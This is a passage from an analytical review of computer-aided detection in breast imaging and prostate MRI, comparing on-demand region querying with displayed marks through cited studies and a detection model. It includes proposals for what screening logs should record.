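MASAI is much stronger evidence than a reader study that the complete system works in screening, where cancer is rare. It is not evidence for click-to-query, because descriptions of the trial's software mention marks and scores but no way to query a single region. The trial also changed how many radiologists read each mammogram and which ones, since only experienced radiologists read alone. Mammograms for single and double reading were in separate worklists, so a radiologist could infer the software's risk rating from the list before opening an image.

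Screening programmes have since chosen different moments to show the software's results. Gommers describes three:

- Radiologists in Córdoba, Spain, saw the findings while they read.
- In Denmark's Capital Region, the software supports decisions only on examinations it rates as suspicious, and radiologists are told to judge the images before considering the marks.
- In a German study, radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software, which revealed a suspicious finding only if they had decided not to recall the woman.

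The German arrangement shows suspicious findings even if the radiologist never asks about them, which addresses the main weakness of querying. All three programmes reported promising results, but none compared its way of displaying marks with another.

It is unclear whether a clinic can still set up Transpara for querying alone, with the marks and examination score switched off. The 2019 study described clicking on a region as one of three functions, with the examination score always on. Accounts of version 2.1.0 describe region scores, examination scores and a button for all the marks, but do not mention clicking on a single region.

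## Reader-selected regions in ultrasound and prostate MRI

In breast ultrasound and prostate MRI, some programs rate only the region that a reader has picked out. Physicians usually judged lesions more accurately with these ratings, and in several studies the least experienced physicians improved most. But most of the studies used lesions that someone had already found, so they cannot show how many lesions a reader would have missed.

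### A rating that does not exist until the reader clicks

With S-Detect, a program on Samsung ultrasound machines, the operator stores an image and places the cursor near the centre of a lesion. The software outlines the lesion and labels it "possibly benign" or "possibly malignant". With Koios DS, the user draws a box around the lesion, usually in two views at right angles, and the program assigns one of four categories, from benign to probably malignant. According to the summary of Koios DS 3.8 released by the FDA (2026), the user can also click on the centre of the lesion and have the program draw the box.

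The software on the Nijmegen workstation had analysed the whole mammogram in advance, and a click only revealed a stored result. S-Detect and Koios DS instead calculate a result from the point or box the reader supplies, so a slightly different placement can change the result. Every query also normally returns a rating, because the software rates whatever is in the box. Koios DS is not meant for normal tissue, so readers can't safely search an image by clicking around it.

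### Rating the same lesions twice

Yongping, Zhou and colleagues, in *Intrasystem Repeatability of S-Detect for Breast Ultrasound Classification With Identical Static Images* (2026), ran S-Detect on 398 breast lesions from 261 women awaiting surgery. At least four weeks later, the operator reloaded the same images, placed the cursor by hand again and reran the software without knowing the first result.

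The label changed for seven lesions, all from "possibly benign" to "possibly malignant". Examination of the tissue after surgery shows what these changes meant:

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers labelled possibly malignant (of 228) | 219 | 221 |
| Harmless lesions labelled possibly malignant (of 170) | 23 | 28 |

The second run therefore corrected the labels of two cancers but mislabeled five benign lesions that the first run had labeled correctly. The area under the ROC curve barely changed, from 0.913 to 0.902, but the software's advice on these seven lesions, in at most seven women, depended on which run the doctor saw.

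Yongping and colleagues attribute the differences to the software rather than the operator, because the procedure was the same both times. But the cursor's position was not exactly the same, and a program that starts from a different point may trace a different outline. Random shifts of the cursor don't fully explain the differences either, because all seven changes went the same way. That would happen only about once in 64 times if both directions were equally likely. Perhaps the operator tended to click in a slightly different part of the lesion in the second session.

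In *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance Utilizing Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (2018), Barinov, Jairaj and colleagues directly tested how the placement of the region affects Koios DS. Some of the researchers worked for the company that makes it. They took the boxes that radiologists had originally drawn around 500 lesions and made 20 altered versions of each, moving every corner at random by up to 20% in each dimension, so a corner of a box 20 millimetres wide could move up to 4 millimetres sideways.

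The area under the ROC curve did not change significantly. The software scores each lesion from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 separates "probably benign", which usually means a follow-up scan, from "suspicious", which usually means a biopsy. Moving the box changed the rating from probably benign to suspicious in 2.7% of comparisons and from suspicious to probably benign in 3.3%. A small change in score is enough to change the rating of a lesion that scores 0.48, but probably not one that scores 0.10. Readers are most likely to want help with borderline lesions, and if these are also borderline for the software, box placement matters more for them than the averages suggest.

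Physicians are less consistent than this. In *Should We Ignore, Follow, or Biopsy?* (Mango, Sun and colleagues, 2020), physicians assessed the same ultrasound images twice, four weeks apart, and their two assessments fell on opposite sides of the equivalent threshold in 13.6% of cases. When the box is placed carefully, its exact position therefore seems to be a minor source of variation compared with the reader's own judgment. The random shifts do not cover larger mistakes, such as boxing only part of a mass or the shadow beside it.

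Placement may matter more in breast MRI. The consultancy Innolitics summarises tests of QuantX, a program that rates lesions on these scans. The program's area under the curve was 0.75 when it outlined the lesions automatically and 0.71 when the outlines varied as they had in a study with readers. The test set had only 111 lesions and each figure has a standard error of 0.05, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

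In ultrasound, the reader also chooses which image to submit. Koios DS had an area under the curve of 0.945 with two views of each lesion and 0.932 with one, according to the FDA summary. *Evaluation of the Quadri-Planes Method in Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Breast Lesions* applied CAD to four planes of each lesion and reported that sensitivity and accuracy improved for both readers.

### Gains in breast ultrasound

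Mango and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments with Koios DS. Fifteen physicians (11 radiologists, two surgeons and two gynaecologists) assessed 900 lesions, 430 of them cancers. They saw 750 of the lesions once with the software's rating and once without it, four weeks apart. They saw the other 150 in the same form both times, so the researchers could measure each reader's consistency.

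| | Ultrasound alone | With Koios DS |
|---|---|---|
| Average area under the ROC curve | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Agreement between readers (Kendall's tau-b, where 1 is perfect) | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Same reader crosses the biopsy line on a second look | 13.6% | 10.8% |

Fourteen of the 15 readers improved. The rise in agreement is harder to interpret, because readers who all see the same rating will agree more even when that rating is wrong. The software reached 0.88 on its own, according to AuntMinnie's *AI bolsters lesion assessment on breast ultrasound*, so the average physician using it did no better than the software alone.

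The current version appears more accurate, since its area under the curve of 0.945 also comes from a test on 900 lesions. But it is unclear how much the newer software helps readers, because the study the FDA summary lists for it, with 15 readers and 900 cases, appears to be the one by Mango and colleagues.

In a Chinese study, S-Detect also helped 15 radiologists without expertise in breast ultrasound assess 313 lesions more accurately, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Breast ultrasound study AI bolsters accuracy and specificity of BI-RADS classifications*. Imaging Technology News' *Computer aided diagnosis improves breast ultrasound expertise* (2023) reports that the main benefit was fewer biopsies of harmless lesions. In *Enhancing Performance of Breast Ultrasound in Opportunistic Screening Women*, which covered 757 patients at nine Chinese centres, S-Detect on its own had a specificity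 of 74%, compared with 54% for conventional reading, and was no less sensitive.

Results for experienced readers are mixed. *Performance of Computer-Aided Diagnosis in Ultrasonography for Detection of Breast Lesions* found that S-Detect raised sensitivity for both an experienced reader and a novice. In *Evaluation of AI diagnostic systems for breast ultrasound* (2025), which tested another program, the improvement was not significant for the most experienced radiologist, who had also done best unaided. A reader who already judges most lesions correctly has less to gain from a program that is about as accurate.

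Newer programs also look for the lesion themselves. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (2026) tested one, Vis-BUS, with six radiologists and 258 examinations. With the software, the area under the curve rose from 0.921 to 0.953 and the median reading time fell from six seconds to three. Accuracy, sensitivity and specificity did not change significantly. The session with the software always came second, so familiarity may have contributed to the faster reading.

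### Ten radiologists and 206 prostate regions

In *Prostate cancer computer aided diagnosis with multiparametric 3 T MR imaging* (2012), Hambrock, Vos and colleagues tested software that rates regions on prostate MRI, at the same Nijmegen hospital that developed click-to-query for mammography. Six of the radiologists had read fewer than 50 prostate scans and four had read more than 100. The researchers, not the radiologists, chose the regions. They marked 206 in advance, 86 malignant and 120 benign, on scans of 34 men who later had their prostates removed.

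For each region, the radiologists first estimated the chance of cancer from 0 to 100%. They then saw the software's estimate and gave a second estimate of their own, as Health Imaging's *MR CAD boosts diagnostic performance for prostate cancer* describes. The table shows the area under the ROC curve. The peripheral zone is the outer part of the prostate, and the transition zone surrounds the urethra.

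| Regions | Software alone | Less experienced readers | Experienced readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 206 | 0.90 | 0.81 → 0.91 | 0.88 → 0.91 |
| Peripheral zone (131) | 0.92 | 0.86 → 0.95 | 0.91 → 0.93 |
| Transition zone (75) | 0.87 | 0.72 → 0.79 | 0.81 → 0.82 |

The three gains were statistically significant only for the less experienced radiologists, but the study had just four experienced readers and could have missed a modest benefit for them. AuntMinnieEurope's *CADx helps characterize focal prostate lesions* reports that experienced observers in a Lyon study did benefit. Like the less experienced observers, they became better at recognising benign lesions in the peripheral zone.

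Hambrock and colleagues write that the less experienced radiologists reached the level of the experienced ones, but this applies to judging regions that someone else has marked. The experiment did not test finding a tumour on a prostate scan, which also takes experience.

### Too little trust or too much

The prostate results give some indication of how readers weigh a rating. In the peripheral zone, the less experienced radiologists did better with the software than either they or the software did alone. They must have corrected some of its errors instead of copying it, unless the second look at each region was enough to help them. In the transition zone they seem to have trusted it too little, since they reached only 0.79 and repeating its estimates would have given 0.87. The experienced radiologists' performance barely changed. The transition zone contained only 19 malignant regions, so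 these figures are rough.

Readers may also discount a rating because they have already made up their minds. Barinov and colleagues had three radiologists assess the 500 ultrasound lesions unaided and then again immediately after seeing the rating from Koios DS. At least four weeks later, the radiologists assessed 450 of them with the rating visible from the start. These are the areas under the ROC curve:

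| Radiologist's experience | Unaided | Rating shown after a first answer | Rating shown from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 20 years | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Over 10 years | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Over 5 years | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The software alone reached 0.86. All three gains were statistically significant when radiologists saw the rating from the start, but none was when they saw it only after giving a first answer. Barinov and colleagues suggest that radiologists who had formed an opinion resisted a rating that contradicted it. The order of the sessions could also explain the difference, because by the last session the radiologists had already seen every lesion and its rating.

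If the researchers are right, a reader should ask for the rating before deciding, at least when the software is more accurate than the reader. But a wrong rating would also do more harm if the reader saw it before deciding. Barinov and colleagues did not report separate results for lesions that the software rated incorrectly, so their experiment can't show how large that harm is.

A reassuring rating from Koios DS should change a reader's estimate of the odds of cancer much more than an alarming one. At the line between follow-up and biopsy, the software has a sensitivity of 97.6% and a specificity of 63.2%, according to the FDA summary. Suppose a reader thinks a lesion has a 10% chance of being cancer, and that the software's errors are unrelated to the reader's. A rating below the line multiplies the odds of cancer by 0.024/0.632, or about 0.04, which lowers the chance to 0.4%. A rating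 above the line multiplies the odds by 0.976/0.368, or about 2.7, which raises the chance to 23%.

The balance between sensitivity and specificity changes with the mode the user selects. *Comparative Study of AI Modes in Ultrasound Diagnosis of Breast Lesions* found a sensitivity of 95.7% in one of S-Detect's three modes and a specificity of 95.8% in another. In the first mode, a result of "possibly benign" is much stronger evidence that a lesion is benign than it is in the second.

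van Zelst, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Validation of radiologists’ findings by computer-aided detection (CAD) software*, calculated what would happen if software had the last word. Eight readers searched automated breast ultrasound scans of 120 women, 30 of whom had cancer, and marked suspicious places without help. The researchers then discarded every finding that had no stored CAD region within 10 millimetres. This is equivalent to querying every finding and obeying every empty query.

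The rule discarded 196 findings that readers had rated as probably benign but in need of follow-up, or as more suspicious. Of these, 171 were harmless and 25 were on cancers. At a specificity of 90%, average sensitivity rose from 65% to 73%, but the gain was not statistically significant (P = .061). Removing so many false alarms let readers accept weaker evidence for the remaining findings.

Some of the lost cancers show that the placement of marks can matter even with stored regions. In two large tumours, the reader and the software both marked the cancer, but more than 10 millimetres apart, so the rule rejected a correct finding. Two other cancers were visible in several scans, and the software marked them in a different scan from the one some readers used. A workstation that links the scans and accepts a click anywhere inside the lesion's outline could avoid both errors. The software missed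 four more cancers completely.

Less experienced readers may benefit from a stricter rule than experienced ones. In a study of thyroid ultrasound, *Experience-dependent integration of a commercial AI system with C-TIRADS* (2026), junior staff did better when they had to move their rating one level in response to the software, while senior staff did better when they could decide whether to reconsider. The researchers regard these results as preliminary.

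### Lesions that nobody selects

When a study supplies the regions, the software rates every lesion in the study, but in a clinic it rates only what the reader selects. Suppose a reader notices 80 of 100 cancers, and sends 75% of those for biopsy unaided and 90% with the software. In a study that supplied those 80 lesions, the biopsy rate would rise from 75% to 90%. Of all 100 cancers, the reader would catch 60 without the software and 72 with it. The study results could be the same for a reader who notices 95 cancers or only 50, because readers in the study don't have to find the lesions themselves.

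Readers who are given a region also learn that someone considered it worth examining, and they are spared the harmless tissue they might have selected themselves. The person who places the box may even know the diagnosis. In *Suspicion for Sarcoma* (2025), a radiologist placed the Koios DS box over breast lesions that a biopsy had already shown to be sarcomas, a rare type of cancer. That is a reasonable way to test whether the software recognises a sarcoma, but a reader in the clinic has to place the box without knowing the diagnosis.

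In handheld ultrasound, a lesion can be missed even earlier, because the person scanning has to find it with the probe before there is an image to select from. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, calls the gain with Koios DS modest and notes that readers achieved it without access to the live examination or the patient's clinical details.

Studies in which readers search the images themselves can count overlooked lesions. In van Zelst and colleagues' study, readers searched complete scans, and the software's veto could not recover a cancer they had failed to mark. Readers also had to look for the nodules in the 2011 Nijmegen chest X-ray experiment, where, at low false-positive rates, scores on request did better than displayed marks. The software had rated locations in advance, so the experiment tested hidden marks rather than ratings calculated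 from a reader's box.

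## Counting the cancers gained and the cancers never queried

On-demand CAD may lead readers to recall more of the cancers they suspect, but it does not help with cancers that CAD marks and readers never query. In a simple model with plausible values, on-demand CAD and displayed marks find almost the same number of cancers, and which finds more depends on quantities that researchers have barely measured. Displaying the unqueried marks at the end of the reading could recover some of the missed cancers, but only with a much stricter threshold than querying needs.

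### A model of the two designs

Take a woman whose mammogram shows a cancer. With on-demand CAD, the chance that the reader recalls her because of it is

D = p[s·r₁ + (1 − s)·r₀],

where

- p is the chance that the reader suspects the lesion and queries it
- s is the chance that the software has marked it
- r₁ is the chance of recall when the query shows a mark
- r₀ is the chance of recall after an empty query.

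Displayed marks have their own values, p′, r₁′ and r₀′, for lesions that the reader suspects without help. They can also alert the reader to other lesions, which adds another term:

D′ = p′[s·r₁′ + (1 − s)·r₀′] + (1 − p′)·s·a.

Here a is the chance that the reader acts on a mark at a cancer they had not suspected.

As an illustration, suppose p = 0.88, s = 0.8, r₁ = 0.85 and r₀ = 0.5 for on-demand CAD, and p′ = 0.84, r₁′ = 0.80, r₀′ = 0.45 and a = 0.5 for displayed marks. The values of p and s are close to the 2010 Nijmegen results, in which readers passed over 12% of the true regions and the software marked 41 of 51 cancer locations. The others are guesses. The lower values for displayed marks are based on the assumption that readers search a little less carefully when marks will appear and judge suspected cancers a little less well.

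| Per 1,000 cancers | On-demand CAD | Displayed marks |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected by the reader | 880 | 840 |
| Suspected and recalled | 686 | 613 |
| Marked but not suspected | 96 | 128 |
| Recalled only because of the mark | 0 | 64 |
| Total recalled | 686 | 677 |

On-demand CAD has the higher sensitivity, 0.686 against 0.677, even though readers never queried 96 of the cancers it marked. In a screening programme with six cancers per thousand examinations, that difference is one extra cancer detected in about 18,000 examinations.

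The designs break even when acting on unexpected marks exactly makes up for the other losses:

a = (0.6864 − 0.6132) / (0.16 × 0.8) ≈ 0.57.

If readers act on more than 57% of the marks at cancers they had not suspected, displayed marks find more cancers.

### Which assumptions decide the result

Small changes to the guesses reverse the order. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

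| Assumption | On-demand CAD | Displayed marks | Break-even a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 0.686 | 0.677 | 0.57 |
| Readers search equally well (p′ = 0.88) | 0.686 | 0.690 | 0.46 |
| Readers judge suspected lesions equally well (r₁′ = 0.85, r₀′ = 0.5) | 0.686 | 0.719 | 0.24 |
| Software marks only 30% of unsuspected cancers | 0.686 | 0.637 | None |

If displaying marks harmed neither search nor judgment, readers would find at least as many cancers as they would with the marks hidden, because the extra term in the model can't be negative. The argument for hiding marks therefore requires that displaying them either harms search or judgment or leads to too many unnecessary recalls, which the model leaves out.

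The evidence for such harm among radiologists is weak. The judgment gap may also be small once both designs show region scores, since accuracy was almost identical in Gommers's comparison. However, that test used one button for all the marks instead of separate queries.

### Readers who suspect a lesion but do not ask

In the model, on-demand detection is proportional to p. With the original values, it falls below detection with displayed marks once p drops from 0.88 to about 0.87. At p = 0.7, on-demand detection is 0.546.

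The formula is too pessimistic about low uptake, however, because it treats every lesion without a query as a miss. A reader can also recall a woman without consulting the software. Let n be the chance that the reader suspects the lesion, q the chance that they then query it, and u the chance that they recall the woman if they do not. The formula becomes

D = n{q[s·r₁ + (1 − s)·r₀] + (1 − q)·u}.

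With n = 0.88 and an illustrative u of 0.70, detection depends on q as follows:

| Share of suspected lesions queried | Detection |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.686 |
| 75% | 0.669 |
| 50% | 0.651 |
| 34% | 0.640 |
| 0% | 0.616 |

The 34% row uses the rate at which Kunar's students asked for help. At that rate, readers would get only about a third of the possible benefit from the software, but they would do no worse than without it. Not asking matters less if readers skip the query mainly when they are already sure a lesion is cancer, because u is then high, and more if they skip it because they are wrongly sure a lesion is harmless.

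### Overlooked cancers are harder for the software too

The model uses the same s for suspected and unsuspected cancers. This probably overstates the benefit of displayed marks, because the reader and the software can both miss the same faint lesion.

In *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2024) tested Transpara 1.7.0 on mammograms from Norwegian screening, where two radiologists read every mammogram. Transpara gave its top examination score to 93% of 949 cancers found at screening, but to only 40% of 305 interval cancers, which were found between screening rounds. Its marks were in the right place for all 126 screen-detected cancers in a random sample, but for only 93 of 120 interval cancers (78%). Multiplying 40% by 78% gives about 31% of interval cancers with both a top score and a correctly placed mark.

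A tomosynthesis study with a different design gave a similar figure. Bahl and colleagues found that an AI program correctly located nearly a third of interval cancers, according to The ASCO Post's *AI Enhances Detection of Missed Breast Cancers on Screening Tomosynthesis*.

If the software marks 30% of the cancers that readers do not suspect, displayed marks cannot make up the difference in the example, even if readers act on every one. But some interval cancers were not visible at screening, and a fair calculation must use the same group of cancers throughout. Norway's programme finds 5.6 cancers per thousand examinations, and another 1.8 appear as interval cancers, so screening does not find about 24% of the total. Setting p at 0.76 and p′ at 0.72 to reflect this lowers the break-even a to 0.8, which is still high.

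The Norwegian review also suggests that a is low. Four radiologists who knew where each cancer later appeared reviewed the 93 correctly marked interval cancers. They judged that 13 had been obvious at screening and another 12 had shown subtle signs that would not necessarily justify recall. The other 68 showed nothing specific or nothing at all. On this evidence, readers might act on 14% to 27% of such marks, though hindsight may have made even those lesions look clearer than they were.

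*Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms* examined earlier mammograms from women whose breast cancer was later found at screening. Two AI models correctly marked some of these cancers on mammograms taken two or four years before diagnosis. Radiologists classified 83% to 89% of the correctly marked examinations as negative or as showing only non-specific signs, so a reader can look at a correctly placed mark and see nothing convincing there.

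These estimates of *a* apply to cancers that careful readers had missed. A single tired reader may overlook more obvious lesions, for which both *s* and *a* would be higher.

### Displaying the unopened marks at the end

Samulski and colleagues proposed displaying the most suspicious unopened regions after the reading. This would keep the first search unaided and add a term of the same form as the one for displayed marks, (1 − p)·s·a. Detection would rise by 4.8 percentage points with s = 0.8 and a = 0.5, and by 0.9 points with s = 0.3 and a = 0.25, values closer to the Norwegian evidence.

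The number of false marks is the obstacle to displaying the regions that readers leave unopened. In the 2010 experiment, the average reader left 274.2 false regions unopened, along with five true regions that they had not reported. Displaying all of them would show about 55 false marks for every true one, even in a set where a third of the examinations contained a cancer.

The ratio of false to true regions would be far worse in screening. The experiment left 2.3 false regions per examination and 0.125 true regions per cancer. At those rates, a thousand examinations with six cancers would leave about 2,285 false regions and 0.75 true ones, or roughly 3,000 to one. A reader would work through more than two extra marks on each examination and find an overlooked cancer about once in 1,300 examinations.

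The threshold that suits querying is therefore wrong for the final display. A workstation could use a low threshold for showing results when a radiologist queries a region, and a high one for marking unopened regions at the end. An early version of Transpara used a similar split for soft-tissue lesions, but radiologists could see the marks during the reading, including at places they had already queried.

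### The same calculation with current software

Newer programs make fewer false marks than the one used in 2010. In *Reduction of False-Positive Markings on Mammograms* (2019), Mayo, Kent and colleagues ran an older CAD program and an AI program on the same 242 cancer-free examinations. False marks fell from 0.92 to 0.29 per image, and the share of examinations with no marks rose from 17% to 48%. The study included only three cancers, so it shows little about sensitivity.

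The table below applies the 2010 querying behaviour to current products, with readers leaving 12.2% of the true marks and 50.2% of the false marks unopened. The calculation uses an assumed rate of six cancers per thousand examinations. The figures for ProFound Detection 4.0 and Transpara 2.1.0 come from summaries that the FDA released in 2024, and those for Genius AI Detection come from Hologic's *Genius AI® Detection Solution*. The FDA summaries give the share of cancer-free examinations flagged, so the calculation counts one false mark for each flagged cancer-free examination.

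| Software | Cancers detected | False output | Unopened false marks per true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageChecker 8.0, as used in 2010 | 80% | 2 marks per normal image | 3,000 |
| Genius AI Detection | 94% | 0.9 marks per examination | 650 |
| ProFound Detection 4.0, with earlier images | 90% | 38% of examinations flagged | 290 or more |
| Transpara 2.1.0, sensitive setting | 97.4% | 30% of examinations flagged | 210 or more |
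| Transpara 2.1.0, specific setting | 95.2% | 20% of examinations flagged | 140 or more |
| Transpara 2.1.0, elevated-risk setting | 80.8% | 3% of examinations flagged | 25 or more |

This table cannot be used to rank the products, because their makers tested them on different examinations, and the ProFound figures are for tomosynthesis. The three Transpara settings can be compared with each other. According to the FDA summary, they were tested on the same 2D mammograms, and a cancer counted as detected only if the software located it correctly in at least one view. The elevated-risk setting misses about 17 more of every 100 cancers than the sensitive setting, but flags 90% fewer healthy women.

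Even 25 to one is optimistic, because a flagged examination can contain several false marks. AuntMinnie's *False-positive DBT findings differ between AI, radiologists* describes research from the University of California, Los Angeles, in which Transpara 1.7.1 wrongly flagged 304 of 3,183 tomosynthesis examinations, with about three false findings in each. Only 49 of the software's 981 false findings matched one that a radiologist had flagged.

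The ratio for Transpara's strictest setting rises to about 80 to one with three false marks per flagged examination. It would rise to about 150 to one if readers also left 95% of the false marks unopened, because most lay where no radiologist saw a problem. Readers probably query more places than they recall, so the true share of unopened marks should be lower than 95%. Many of these marks would also be quick to dismiss, since 40% of the findings that only the software flagged were benign calcifications.

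False marks on masses may do more harm than false marks on calcifications. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers corrected the software's error for 63% of benign large calcifications and 46% of benign microcalcifications, but for only 21% of benign masses. A final display might therefore need a stricter threshold for masses than for calcifications.

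The rate of false marks also depends on the type of patient. *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System for Detection of Invasive Lobular Carcinoma* reports an average of 3.9 false marks per mammogram among 124 women with that cancer, and women with extremely dense breasts were more likely to have one. A clinic would need to measure the rate on its own patients before choosing a threshold.

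The Norwegian results allow a check that does not rely on the 2010 clicks. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a review of seven studies, found that Transpara flagged a pooled 72% of cancer-free examinations at the lowest threshold and 11% at the highest. At 11%, about 107 healthy women per thousand would have a flagged examination. In the same thousand, Koch and colleagues' figures imply 0.56 interval cancers with a correct mark, or about 190 flagged healthy women for each such cancer. Counting only interval cancers with obvious or significant signs raises this to about 700. The final display would omit some of these marks because the reader had already queried them, but the result suggests that even a threshold that flags only the top tenth of examinations is too loose.

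### What a trial or query log should measure

It would be hard to choose between the designs using a trial that only counted cancers. Detecting the difference between 0.686 and 0.677 with 80% power would require about 40,000 cancers in each group, or nearly seven million examinations per group at six cancers per thousand. Measuring the separate quantities is more practical, and a workstation could record most of them automatically.

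| Quantity | What to record |
|---|---|
| p and p′ | Every click, including empty queries, and every finding reported without a query |
| s | Whether the software marked the exact site of each cancer, separately for lesions the reader did and did not suspect |
| r₁ and r₀ | The reader's suspicion before the query, the result and score shown, and the final decision |
| a | Marks displayed at places the reader had not suspected, and whether the reader then acted on them |
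| Cost | The same records for healthy women, with reading time and unnecessary recalls |

The log must also include cancers that appear later. A clinic that examined only the cancers it had found would see that readers had suspected nearly all of them and conclude that p was close to 1. Norway's programme counts interval cancers for 24 months after screening, so a reliable estimate of p takes at least that long.

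Having readers rate their suspicion before each query would show how much the software's result changed their decision. Without these ratings, r₁ could be higher than r₀ simply because marked cancers are easier to recognise, and a study couldn't tell. But rating every query would slow readers down and might make them commit to a first opinion, so a study could ask for ratings on a random sample of queries.

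The software can give an examination a high score without finding the cancer, so the location of its marks matters. Only one of the seven studies in the review reported location errors, but in Norway the software marked the wrong place for 27 of the 120 interval cancers with a top score.

An ordinary on-demand log cannot measure a, because readers never see the marks they don't query. The reader study in *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* was better suited to this. Seven radiologists read 122 examinations, 90 of them with missed cancers, and first chose areas for recall without help. They then saw the software's marks and scores and could add or remove areas, while an observer recorded each change and its location. The additions at marked cancers give an estimate of a, provided the study also establishes whether the reader had noticed the lesion and dismissed it, which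 eye tracking or a record of earlier queries could help show.

In routine screening, the final display could supply the same data. Norway invites about 580,000 women every two years and about three-quarters attend, so its programme produces roughly 220,000 examinations a year. At Norwegian cancer rates, 100,000 examinations would include about 740 cancers. If readers failed to suspect 12% of them and the software marked 30% of those, the estimate of *a* would rest on only about 27 cancers, with a margin of error of up to 19 percentage points. Several years of national data would narrow that margin enough to show whether *a* is nearer 0.2 or 0.5.
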